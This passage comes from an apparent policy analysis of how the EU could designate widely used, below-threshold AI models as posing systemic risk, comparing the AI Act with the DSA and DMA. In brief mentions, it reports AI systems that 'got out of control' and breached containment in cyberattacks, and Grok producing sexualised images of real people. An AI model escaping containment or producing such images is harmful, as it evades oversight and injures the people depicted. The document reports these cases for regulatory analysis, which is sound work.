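Röttger and colleagues are right that people are already receiving false and biased answers from widely used models. It is less certain that the resulting changes in belief are large or lasting enough to harm society. The evidence is strongest for misinformation, where tests show frequent errors that users struggle to notice, but even there a chatbot may be better than the source it replaces. The claim that gender, racial and cultural bias in model outputs causes lasting social harm is still mostly a hypothesis.

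Greater capability can also increase some risks and reduce others. As models improve, their help with weapons becomes more dangerous, while factual errors become less common. The table separates these effects from the effects of one model's reach. Reach means use by people, except in the row on shared services, where it means use by businesses.

| Harm | Effect of greater capability | Effect of one model's reach | Depends mainly on |
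|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Increases the danger | One malicious user may be enough | Capability |
| Political influence | Somewhat increases persuasiveness | Multiplies any effect on each user | Both, but more on reach |
| Gender and racial bias | Mixed evidence | Exposes more people to the same bias | Reach |
| Cultural bias and uniform writing | Unclear | Matters most if rival models do not share the tendency | Reach, often of many models together |
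| False information | Reduces errors, but does not eliminate them | Exposes more people to the remaining errors | Both; worst for a weak, popular model |
| One fault in many services | May prevent some faults | Spreads the fault to every service that depends on the model | Reach among businesses |
| The same errors in many models | More accurate models share more errors | Matters little if rival models make the same errors | Combined use of similar models |

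## Which widely used models could be designated, and how?

A provider has no duty to tell the Commission how many people use its model. To designate a popular non-frontier model, the Commission would have to open the case itself and find most of the evidence.

### How a case would start

Article 52(4), in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the Commission begin designating a model on its own initiative, perhaps after a complaint or a news report, or in response to a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The Act sets no deadline for either route.

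*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's 60 members, or at least 31, to agree to an alert. Members can start preparing an alert without a request from the AI Office. The alert must identify the provider's contact point, describe the facts and give reasons.

Under *Article 90* in the European Commission's online edition, the panel must have reason to suspect either that a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions in Article 51. The first ground suits a popular model better because it does not mention high-impact capabilities. The panel could use it for a mediocre model that gives millions of people dangerous medical advice, but it would have to describe the danger concretely, and a large number of users would not be enough.

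The Article 51 ground for an alert is circular for a non-frontier model below the compute threshold, because such a model cannot meet Article 51 until the Commission has designated it, and the panel writes the alert before then. *Recital 113*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggests a more sensible reading, in which alerts cover models that "should possibly be classified" as having systemic risk. Article 52(4) refers only to alerts based on a concrete risk, but this matters little because the Commission can read any alert and then act on its own initiative.

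The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. It can request information, evaluate the model or request corrective measures, after informing the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. Otherwise it closes the alert. The rules don't prevent the Commission from designating the model later.

### Finding out how many people use a model

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the Commission demand documents and information. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, and the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The usual purpose is to check whether the provider complies with the Act. This makes requests harder to justify in a case based on reach, because the provider of an undesignated model could object that its user numbers have nothing to do with its compliance.

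An alert would largely remove that objection. Article 90(2) lets the Commission use its investigative powers after an alert "for the purpose of assessing the matter", which is wider than checking compliance. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), that work includes advising on which models belong in the systemic-risk tier. One-third of the panel's members must authorise such a request, and the AI Office can refuse it as unnecessary or disproportionate.

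These powers apply only to the model's provider. As the Heron example showed, much of a model's use may pass through apps and cloud services whose operators hold the usage figures. The panel can hold a hearing with stakeholders if at least three members ask for one, and these operators could voluntarily share their figures there.

The AI Office can also test the model. *Article 92* in the European Commission's online edition allows evaluations to assess compliance when the information already obtained is insufficient, and to investigate systemic risks of models "with systemic risk". A model that the Commission is only considering for designation does not yet fit that description. An alert helps here too, because Article 90(2) also covers the power to evaluate.

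*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to ask for a model's weights and source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Tests with this access could establish how capable a popular model is and how often it gives false answers, but not how many Europeans use it.

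### Decision, reassessment and court

The 2026 implementing regulation provides for hearings before the Commission imposes a fine and gives the provider at least 21 days to respond in writing, but it sets out no procedure for designation. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights partly fills this gap by requiring EU institutions to hear a company before taking an individual decision that would harm it, and to give reasons. The Commission would probably send the provider its provisional findings and invite a reply.

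The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The provider of a popular non-frontier model owes the systemic-risk duties in Article 55 only once the model is designated. In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds on first examination that the provider has broken the Act.

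A provider can ask for reassessment six months after the designation decision at the earliest. It must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then. The Commission has to take the request into account but need not reassess the model. If it does reassess the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

A fall in active users would be a natural reason for a provider to ask the Commission to reconsider a designation. But the 10,000-business-user presumption depends on how many businesses the model is available to, so the Commission could answer that it is still available to as many as before.

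The provider can also challenge the decision before the EU's General Court, normally within two months of being notified, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The duties continue during the case unless a judge suspends them. EU courts generally review the Commission's complex technical assessments only for manifest errors, but they decide for themselves what the law means. A provider with 50 million users would therefore do better to argue that reach cannot replace capability under the Act than to dispute how the Commission weighed a benchmark.

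### Changing the criteria

The Commission could make such cases easier by amending Annex XIII, which Article 52(4) lets it do through delegated acts "specifying and updating the criteria". It could, for example, set a threshold for the end-user indicator, count active instead of registered users, or specify whether a model's users include people who reach it through another company's app.

Under Article 97, Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by three months. The Commission's power to adopt these acts runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

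A delegated act cannot change the essential elements of a law, and the Commission's power here covers only the annex. The Commission could use it to decide that 20 million monthly users indicate a high market impact, but not to remove the link between systemic risk and high-impact capabilities in Article 3(65). Better rules for counting users would therefore not settle the main legal dispute.

### Old models above the compute threshold

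If a widely used older model is in the tier only because of its training compute, its provider has to initiate any challenge to the classification by presenting arguments against it. According to the AI Act Service Desk, the additional duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition and end only when the Commission accepts the provider's arguments. The Commission may consider evidence that arrives after the notification and may set conditions for reassessing the model.

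Suppose a provider shows that its 2024 model, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, now performs far below the best models. The Commission might accept this argument and then, if 60 million Europeans still use the model, open a second case under Annex XIII, as its guidelines allow. The number of users would support designation in that second case.

In that second case, the burden of proof would fall on the Commission rather than on the provider, who must convince the Commission in order to rebut the compute presumption. To designate the model, the Commission must find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a frontier model, and defend that finding in court. A large user base could also weaken a provider's claim that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, but only if the Commission first identifies a risk that meets the definition.

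### An invented model under all seven criteria

A developer trains Plover, a hypothetical language model with 30 billion parameters, on 22 trillion tokens. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training takes about 4 × 10^24 operations. Plover answers questions in a free chatbot and in a popular email program. The email program's users sign in with an account that also registers them for the assistant, so the number of registered users is clear.

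| Criterion in Annex XIII | Plover | Effect on the case |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 30 billion | Weakly against, as many models are much larger |
| (b) Data | 22 trillion tokens | Roughly neutral, since small models can learn from very large data sets |
| (c) Training compute | 4 × 10^24 operations | Against, at 40% of the threshold |
| (d) Inputs and outputs | Text and images in, text out | Neutral, with nothing unusual such as biological sequences |
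| (e) Capabilities | Solves 40% of the tasks in a demanding test on which the best models solve 90% | Strongly against |
| (f) Business users | 30,000 established in the EU | For, as the presumption applies at 10,000 |
| (g) End-users | 50 million registered in the EU | Strongly for, at about one in nine people |

Whether to designate Plover depends on weighing its poor test results in (e) against its high user numbers in (f) and (g). Parameters, data and compute are largely indirect evidence of capability, which the test results measure more directly, so counting the rows for and against would be a mistake.

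On the cumulative reading, which always requires high-impact capabilities, the Commission cannot designate Plover. The result would be the same with 300 million users.

On the alternative reading, where market impact due to reach can replace capability, a model with 50 million users can probably be designated. Its reach would exceed that of a frontier model with 5 million users but not that of one with 120 million, so the outcome would depend on which frontier model the Commission chose for comparison.

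The overall-assessment reading lets the Commission weigh everything together, but the risk must still be connected to advanced capabilities. Plover is so far behind in capability that designation would probably fail. If it solved 82% of the tasks instead of 40%, its user numbers could decide the outcome, provided that the Commission identified a danger that better capabilities increase and wide use multiplies. This is the most convincing of the three readings, so Plover as described would probably not be designated.

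A change to the product could also alter the assessment. If the email program let Plover send messages and make payments without asking the user, the assessment under criterion (e), which covers autonomy and access to tools, would change somewhat. The Commission would then have a concrete risk to investigate, although wide deployment would not make Plover one of the most capable models.

### When is a small model part of a larger one?

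Before it treats a small model as a new candidate, the Commission has to establish that the model is not already in the tier. The AI Act Service Desk explains that all versions descended from the same large pre-training run count as one model if the same provider makes them. (Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large data set.) This affects small models in different ways:

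- If a provider fine-tunes a frontier model or stores its parameters less precisely so that it runs more cheaply, the result is the same model in law. It needs no designation, however many people use it.
- If the provider gives a small model its own pre-training run, that model is separate, even under the same brand name. With less than 10^25 operations and no high-impact capabilities, it stays outside unless the Commission designates it.
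- If another company modifies the model, that company normally becomes the provider of a new model only when the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Plover, that would be about 1.3 × 10^24 operations.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, can give the small model much of a frontier model's skill while keeping it well below the threshold of 10^25 operations. The computation used to generate the training data counts towards the small model's total unless the data are publicly accessible, but the computation used to train the larger model does not. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so generating one trillion tokens of training data with a 500-billion-parameter model adds about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold.

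The definition of a model also limits how long a designation lasts in practice. Suppose the Commission designates Plover, and its developer then pre-trains a successor and moves the chatbot and the email program to it. All 50 million users would then be using a new model, so the Commission would have to start the designation process again. If the developer only keeps improving Plover, the designation still covers every update.

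The rules for older models could cause further delay. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Later releases from the same pre-training run may have the same deadline, because they count as the same model. Even if the Commission designated a popular model from 2024 now, its provider might not have to comply until that date.

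### Which real models might qualify?

The small models behind free chatbots are the most obvious candidates. Companies often serve free users with a cheaper model, at least once they reach a limit. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, free users who reached their limit were switched to a smaller version called GPT-5 mini. OpenAI reported an average of about 120.4 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, but this figure does not show how many of them received answers from the small model. OpenAI has not published the small model's training compute. If the model was derived from the same pre-training run as a larger GPT-5 model, it may already be in the systemic-risk tier. The AI Act Service Desk acknowledges that answering this kind of question may require technical details that are not public.

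Models on phones are much more likely to be below the threshold. In 2025 Apple described an on-device language model of about three billion parameters, which app developers can also use. By the same rule of thumb, a model of that size would have to be trained on roughly 560 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations. Meta's larger Llama-3.1-8B was trained on about 15 trillion. Google's Gemini Nano, another small model for phones, shares its brand with frontier models, but it is not clear from the name whether it counts as part of one of them. Phone sales would greatly overstate the use of these models, and there are no reliable public figures for how many Europeans use them each month.

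Assistants in messaging apps have the largest potential audience, because people do not need to install anything. In May 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the Meta AI assistant had one billion monthly users across the company's apps, which include WhatsApp and Instagram. That figure was worldwide, with no separate total for the EU.

Meta had based the assistant on its Llama 4 models the month before. One of them, Maverick, uses 17 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations for the main training run. Meta also used a much larger model's outputs in the training, and the computation for those outputs might count too, so the legal total is uncertain. Maverick illustrates how a model below the threshold can gain a huge audience, but Meta may have changed the assistant's model since then, so the 2025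 figures do not establish which model Europeans use today.

The reach of popular open-weight models is the hardest to assess, although their training compute is often easier to estimate. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, is far below the compute threshold. Meta reported 1.2 billion downloads of Llama models by April 2025, but that figure covers many models and all countries, and downloads are a poor measure of use. A model like this could have a very large reach in the EU without anyone being able to prove it.

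Messaging assistants are probably the most practical place for the Commission to begin, because the same company may provide the model and run the apps. The Commission could then learn both the training compute and the number of users from a single request for information.

### ESM3 and designation without reach

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed public argument for designating a model below the compute threshold, though the argument is unrelated to user numbers. ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and ESM3 predicts the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is openly available, while the 7 billion and 98 billion parameter versions can be used only through an API with safety filters.

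The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing and weaponising an agent. The researchers based these qualitative judgements on the model's documentation and did not test whether ESM3 helps anyone in a laboratory. They also cite other researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to the danger.

Their case under Annex XIII is that the annex names biological sequences as an example of a special type of input and output, and that scientists regard ESM3 as a leading model for protein design. These grounds fit the purpose of the upper tier better than Plover's popularity does, because recital 110 mentions lower barriers to weapons development as a risk.

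Only a general-purpose AI model can enter the tier, and ESM3 may not be one, though Plover clearly is. Under the Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model is normally one that was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. Qureshi and colleagues argue that the Commission could read "general-purpose" more broadly, so that a wide range of tasks within biology would be enough, though they would prefer it to revise the guidelines as well. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model even if it is not general-purpose.

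The open version, the smallest, probably took less than 10^23 operations to train, so it would miss the guidelines' compute criterion as well as the one for language. The paper gives a training compute of 1.07 × 10^24 operations on 771 billion tokens, but that figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version. Reaching it would take about 165 passes through the data with the open version's 1.4 billion parameters, but only two or three with the largest version's 98 billion. This weakens the case for designating the version that anyone can download, although the guidelines leave room for exceptions.

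### What have the AI Office and the panel done so far?

The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, and its own enforcement powers took effect two months later. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a European Commission text, describes technical dialogues with providers as "a first tool of choice" and formal powers as a step for when dialogue is not enough. A designation case would probably begin with a technical dialogue too.

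The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on 24 August, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. All of them provide general-purpose AI models, and Mätzler reports that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. The AI Office was evidently already in contact with providers that have no systemic-risk models. In Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the subjects of the requests as cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and did not mention user numbers.

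The Commission's next requests went to frontier companies. In October it demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports. The panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, state whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed as a result. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats this as the first real test of the rules. It tests how the Commission deals with advanced capabilities, and the number of users hardly matters.

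Staffing may also keep the AI Office focused on frontier models. Shortly before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Building a case for designation based on market reach would take time that these staff also need for incidents at the leading laboratories, and would require usage data that the AI Office does not routinely receive.

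The panel may take a broader view. At its meeting on 23 November, it discussed the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, weapons, loss of control, and "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks". The last area is the most relevant to a popular non-frontier model, because it could include the persuasion and misinformation that wide use multiplies. The members had not yet adopted a work plan, and the Commission described the discussions as a basis for further work in the coming months.

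The Commission's account of the meeting, published on 25 November, mentions neither a qualified alert nor a designation. The panel could have issued an alert without announcing it, because its transparency rules do not expressly require it to publish alerts, but the Commission would have to put any designated model on its public list.

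## How does EU platform law regulate by user numbers?

On 31 August 2026, the Commission placed ChatGPT in the top tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA). Once the Commission had classified ChatGPT as a search engine, user numbers were enough to place it in that tier, and the Commission did not have to show how capable the underlying models were. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) also relies on user numbers, though less automatically. Both laws regulate services or the companies behind them, so they do not cover models that reach people in other ways.

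### The DSA: 45 million users and a list of duties

The DSA regulates online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Some of its rules apply to platforms of any size. Its most prominent rules apply only to "very large" online platforms and search engines, which the Commission itself designates and supervises (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

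Platforms and search engines must publish their EU user numbers at least every six months, so the Commission usually learns from the company itself that a service may qualify for designation. Amazon reported on 17 February 2023 that its European store had more than 45 million monthly users. The Commission sent its preliminary findings five days later, consulted Luxembourg, where the company is established, and designated the store on 25 April. Amazon did not dispute the number but later challenged the law. The additional duties that come with designation begin four months after the Commission notifies the provider.

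In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union summarised what designation involves. The provider must:

- assess the systemic risks of its service, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children;
- reduce those risks, if necessary by changing how the service works;
- pay for an independent audit;
- give researchers access to some of its data;
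- offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, and publish a searchable record of its advertisements;
- pay the Commission a supervisory fee.

The DSA classifies platforms and search engines as "very large" by their number of users, regardless of technical sophistication. An online clothes shop with 50 million monthly users qualifies, even though a technically advanced search engine with 2 million does not. The justification is that a platform's risks change in scope and impact once it reaches a significant share of the population.

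Amazon argued that shops cannot cause "systemic" risks because, unlike banks, they do not form an interconnected system in which one failure spreads to the next. The General Court rejected this argument, holding that systemic risks under the DSA are risks to society as a whole that could affect a significant part of the EU's population. The AI Act defines the term more narrowly, requiring that a systemic risk also be specific to high-impact capabilities.

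### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

OpenAI reported an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to March 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). That is about a third more than in the previous six months, and three and a half times the threshold of 45 million. The Commission publishes such numbers without endorsing the method behind them (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). The method hardly matters here, because OpenAI would have had to overcount by more than 250% for the true number to fall below the threshold.

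It was harder to decide what kind of service ChatGPT is. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that ChatGPT gained this ability when OpenAI connected it to the web, and that OpenAI had treated it as a search engine in its transparency reports since 2024. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* gave a similar reason, that ChatGPT can direct people to websites when they ask. The source added that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok.

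The Commission designated ChatGPT rather than a GPT model because the DSA applies to services, and a model on its own is neither a platform nor a search engine. This helps the regulator because the designation continues if OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT, whereas under the AI Act a successor with its own pre-training run would need a new assessment. But the DSA covers the model only where it forms part of ChatGPT, so the designation does not extend to a bank's customer service chatbot that uses the same model through OpenAI's API.

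According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI must comply with the additional duties by January 2027. It is still unclear how far those duties extend to ordinary chat. ChatGPT may not search the web when a person asks it to improve a letter or talks to it about feeling depressed. The 159.1 million users are only part of ChatGPT's EU audience.

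Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and that the decision does not appear to separate its functions. They compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. They also suggest that chat could be included through Article 34 of the DSA, which requires a provider to assess risks from its service and "related systems". This seems plausible, since people use search and chat in the same window and often in the same conversation. OpenAI could reply that this would extend a designation for search to everything the company offers alongside it.

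Even on a narrow reading, OpenAI must examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, and how its search answers might affect elections or public health. Vetted researchers will be able to request data to study these risks. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy organisation, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Similar access to ChatGPT data could help test whether small biases in ordinary answers change what people believe, which is the weakest assumption in the case against popular models.

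### The DMA: numbers as a presumption

The DMA is about fair competition. It regulates "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. The services it covers include search engines, social networks, marketplaces, messaging services, browsers, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing.

A gatekeeper must meet three conditions, none of which contains a number. As the General Court of the European Union explained in *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024), the numbers only create presumptions:

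- A company has a significant impact on the internal market if it offers the same service in at least three member states and has either an annual EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years or an average market value of €75 billion in the last one.
- Its service is an important gateway if, in the last financial year, it had at least 45 million monthly active end-users in the EU and at least 10,000 yearly active business users established there.
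- Its position is entrenched and durable if the service reached both user thresholds in each of the last three financial years.

The AI Act's threshold of 10,000 business users probably comes from this list, but the Act uses it to presume something different. Under the DMA, the number of business users helps to show that a service is an important gateway, while impact on the internal market depends on turnover or market value. Under Annex XIII(f) of the AI Act, 10,000 business users are enough to presume a high impact on the market. If each of them paid €20 a month, the provider would earn €2.4 million a year from them, about one three-thousandth of the DMA's turnover threshold.

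An annex to the DMA explains how to count users of each kind of service. For operating systems, business users are developers who published, updated or offered an application during the year. A comparable rule for AI models would count developers who had a working product built on the model and leave out dormant accounts.

A company that meets the thresholds can argue that it is exceptionally not a gatekeeper. The Commission accepted such arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser in September 2023. The Commission can also designate a company or add a service that falls below the thresholds if a market investigation finds that all three conditions are met. It added Apple's iPadOS this way in April 2024. iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users but not quite enough end-users.

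This power resembles designation under Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act, because the Commission makes an individual assessment in both cases. But under the DMA the Commission knows what it has to prove, since the same three conditions apply above and below the thresholds. The AI Act is less clear, because Article 51 refers to "an impact equivalent" to something it does not describe.

| | DSA | DMA | AI Act, Annex XIII(f) and (g) |
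|---|---|---|---|
| What the Commission designates | An online platform or search engine | A company, for particular services | A general-purpose AI model |
| What it counts | Active users in the EU | Active end-users and active business users in the EU | Registered business users with access to the model; registered end-users |
| Threshold | 45 million | 45 million end-users and 10,000 business users, plus turnover or market value | 10,000 business users; none for end-users |
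| Period | Monthly average over six months | Last financial year, and three years for a durable position | None |
| Effect of reaching it | The Commission must designate the service | Presumption of gatekeeper status, which the company can contest | Presumption of high market impact, which is one of seven criteria |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce systemic risks, audits, data access for researchers | Fair treatment of business users and competitors, and limits on combining personal data | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report incidents, cybersecurity |

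Vermeulen and Lemoine think a DMA designation of ChatGPT "no longer looks far-fetched" now that the Commission treats it as a search engine. The DMA does not list generative AI as a separate kind of service. If the Commission did designate ChatGPT, most of the duties would concern competition, so they would do little about false or biased answers.

### User counts in court

Companies have challenged both laws before the General Court. The judgments deal with problems that would also arise if the Commission designated an AI model because of its reach, although they do not interpret the AI Act.

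**Who counts as a user?** The Commission could count all 83 million of Zalando's monthly visitors as platform users because the company could not tell which of them had seen other traders' information, according to *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own goods and also lets other traders sell on its site. Only the traders' part is an online platform under the DSA. Zalando estimated from its sales that about 30 million people a month used that part, which would have kept it below the threshold. But the site often showed the same product page whether Zalando or a trader was selling an item, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size.

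A chatbot that divides questions among several models raises a similar problem. Suppose it has 60 million users and its provider cannot establish how many received answers from the smallest model. The Commission could cite Zalando to attribute all 60 million to that model. The comparison is imperfect because the DSA counts people who have seen certain information, while Annex XIII refers to registered users. A chatbot provider can also usually find out which model produced an answer. The judgment would help the Commission most against a provider that had chosen not to record this.

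Most people who use Meta's Messenger service also use Facebook, and Meta argued that the Commission should have left them out when it counted Messenger's users. The General Court disagreed, as reported in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026). By the same logic, a model's provider could not exclude everyone who also uses another model from its user count. The ruling does not settle whether the Commission may count one person twice for the same model, as happened in the Heron example with people who used both the chatbot and the travel app.

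Amazon argued that EU legislators should have added qualitative criteria to the DSA's user threshold or made the threshold a rebuttable presumption, as in the DMA. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria before proposing the law, but expected them to make designation slower, costlier and less predictable. The General Court accepted this reasoning and dismissed Amazon's action. It gave the legislators broad discretion and asked only whether their choice was manifestly inappropriate.

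The legislators could therefore probably have put widely used AI models in the upper tier by user numbers alone, as the November 2023 draft would have done for business users. The judgment does not allow the Commission to do so on its own. The AI Act sets seven criteria, and the Commission must follow the slower process they require.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, met all the DMA thresholds, with 125 million EU end-users in 2022, and tried to rebut the resulting presumption that it was a gatekeeper. It argued that most of its market value came from China, that many TikTok users also used other networks, and that TikTok was a challenger to Meta and Google. The General Court rejected these arguments, partly because TikTok had quickly grown to half the size of Facebook and Instagram (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Markets Act*, 2024).

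The court held that a company can use arguments without figures, but they must relate directly to the presumptions and call them into question with a "high degree of plausibility", so raising doubts is not enough. ByteDance appealed, and on 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed keeping this standard and dismissing the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, criticises the opinion for departing from ordinary competition law. He also reports that, in the Advocate General's view, the Commission must open a market investigation if a company meets the standard, which favours companies because under the DMA it only "may" do so.

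The AI Act's procedure for contesting the compute presumption uses similar language to the DMA's, including the word "exceptionally". Unlike the DMA, it does not require arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The General Court relied on both words, so a model provider might face a somewhat lower standard than ByteDance did. The AI Act sets no standard for rebutting the presumption based on 10,000 business users in Annex XIII(f), so the DMA judgment offers even less guidance there.

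**How recent must the data be?** The General Court held that the Commission had to consider the facts as they stood when it designated Meta under the DMA, and annulled the part of the designation that concerned Facebook Marketplace. On 31 July 2023, five weeks before the designation, Meta had limited the number of listings each user could publish, which removed the criterion the Commission had used to identify business users. The Commission relied on data from the previous three years without properly analysing this change.

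The business-user indicator in Annex XIII has no time period. If a provider closed most of its European accounts a month before designation, the Commission could still cite the 10,000 businesses that once had access. After the Marketplace judgment, doing so would be risky unless the Commission explained why the old number still showed a high market impact.

Companies can also reduce their user numbers after designation. Hirst (2025) reports that Meta removed more than 150,000 EU sellers from Marketplace shortly before asking the Commission to release the service from the DMA. The Commission agreed, and Agence Europe's *European Commission expects "limited" impact following cancellation of Meta's designation as gatekeeper* (2026) notes that Marketplace lost its designation in April 2025 because it no longer had enough business users. A threshold gives companies a reason to keep their user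 numbers below it, although they sometimes do so by making the service smaller, which may also reduce the risk.

**Disputes over the counting method.** The Commission charges services designated under the DSA a fee based partly on their user numbers. Because companies had counted users differently, the Commission made its own estimates with data from the analytics firms Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and attached the method to each company's fee decision. Meta and TikTok sued, and in September 2025 the General Court annulled their fee decisions for 2023.

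In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union accepted that the Commission could use a common method and outside data to count users, but found that it had adopted the method in the wrong kind of legal act. The DSA required the Commission to set out how it calculates fees in a delegated act, which Parliament and the Council can block, and user numbers were an essential part of that calculation. The court kept the fee decisions in force temporarily so that the Commission would not have to repay money that the companies still owed in principle.

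The AI Act permits a delegated act on the designation criteria but does not expressly require one before the Commission counts users. The Commission could probably estimate a single model's users in a designation decision and explain its method there. A delegated act would be much safer if the Commission wanted to apply a general method to every provider, such as the monthly reports that Röttger and colleagues propose. Even then, it might not be enough to make app operators and cloud companies report their figures.

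The lack of a common method also causes problems. After losing its case, Zalando told Euronews that uncertainty about user counts leads to uneven application of the law. Companies have an interest in making this complaint, but the Commission gave a similar reason for replacing companies' figures with its own in the fee decisions.

### When a model is part of a designated platform

A model inside a designated service may fall under both the DSA and the AI Act. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the DSA's risk-management rules apply to an AI model or system that a provider embeds in a very large platform or search engine. The provider is then presumed to have fulfilled the "corresponding obligations" of the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

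Suppose a social network with 80 million EU users integrates Plover, the invented model from the previous section, and the Commission designates Plover because its answers might influence elections. The DSA already requires the network to assess and reduce risks to elections. The recital suggests that, within the network, this would count as fulfilling the AI Act's duty to do the same for Plover. The duty to protect the model's weights from cyberattacks would remain, because the DSA has no close equivalent. The DSA assessment would also leave out people who use Plover in the separate email program.

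Designating a model for its reach would therefore add least on the largest platforms, where the Commission can most easily prove reach. But the recital's effect is uncertain because no article of the AI Act contains the presumption. It is also unclear whether Plover's developer could benefit from the presumption if another company ran the social network and carried out the DSA assessment.

The Digital Omnibus on AI mainly changed supervision in this area and did not turn the recital's presumption into an article. The AI Office, instead of national authorities, supervises AI systems in designated platforms and search engines, as well as most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Commission's November 2025 proposal described the DSA's risk assessments and audits as the first point of entry for examining AI systems on designated services, while keeping the AI Office's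 power to enforce the AI Act afterwards. The Omnibus makes it easier for one authority to see both the service and the model, but it does not add user numbers as a ground for designating models.

### What the DSA could do about Grok

The Grok case shows that the harm a model causes can depend heavily on where people use it. In late December 2025 and January 2026, people on the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs so that real people appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Grok posted many of the images publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

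On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a DSA investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's functions to the network. The Commission did not need to establish how capable Grok was, because X was already a designated platform. X could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission could not have used the AI Act's enforcement powers against the model's provider until August 2026, when they took effect.

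X's designation did not cover Grok's separate app and website. Journalists found that the app could still produce sexualised images after X had restricted the function on the network. The designation also did not cover other companies' image generators, which people can use to make such images without a social network. Wide use of Grok on X made the harm much larger, and posting the images in replies exposed the victims to a bigger audience, but a single image can seriously harm the person it shows.

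The legislators responded by using the Digital Omnibus to ban AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems whose providers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent such material. Compliance is mandatory from 2 December 2026. The ban applies regardless of reach, to a small "nudifying" app as well as to a chatbot with millions of users. This approach suits harms that legislators can describe precisely, but a similar ban on slight political bias would be much harder to write.

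### Widely used models outside designated platforms

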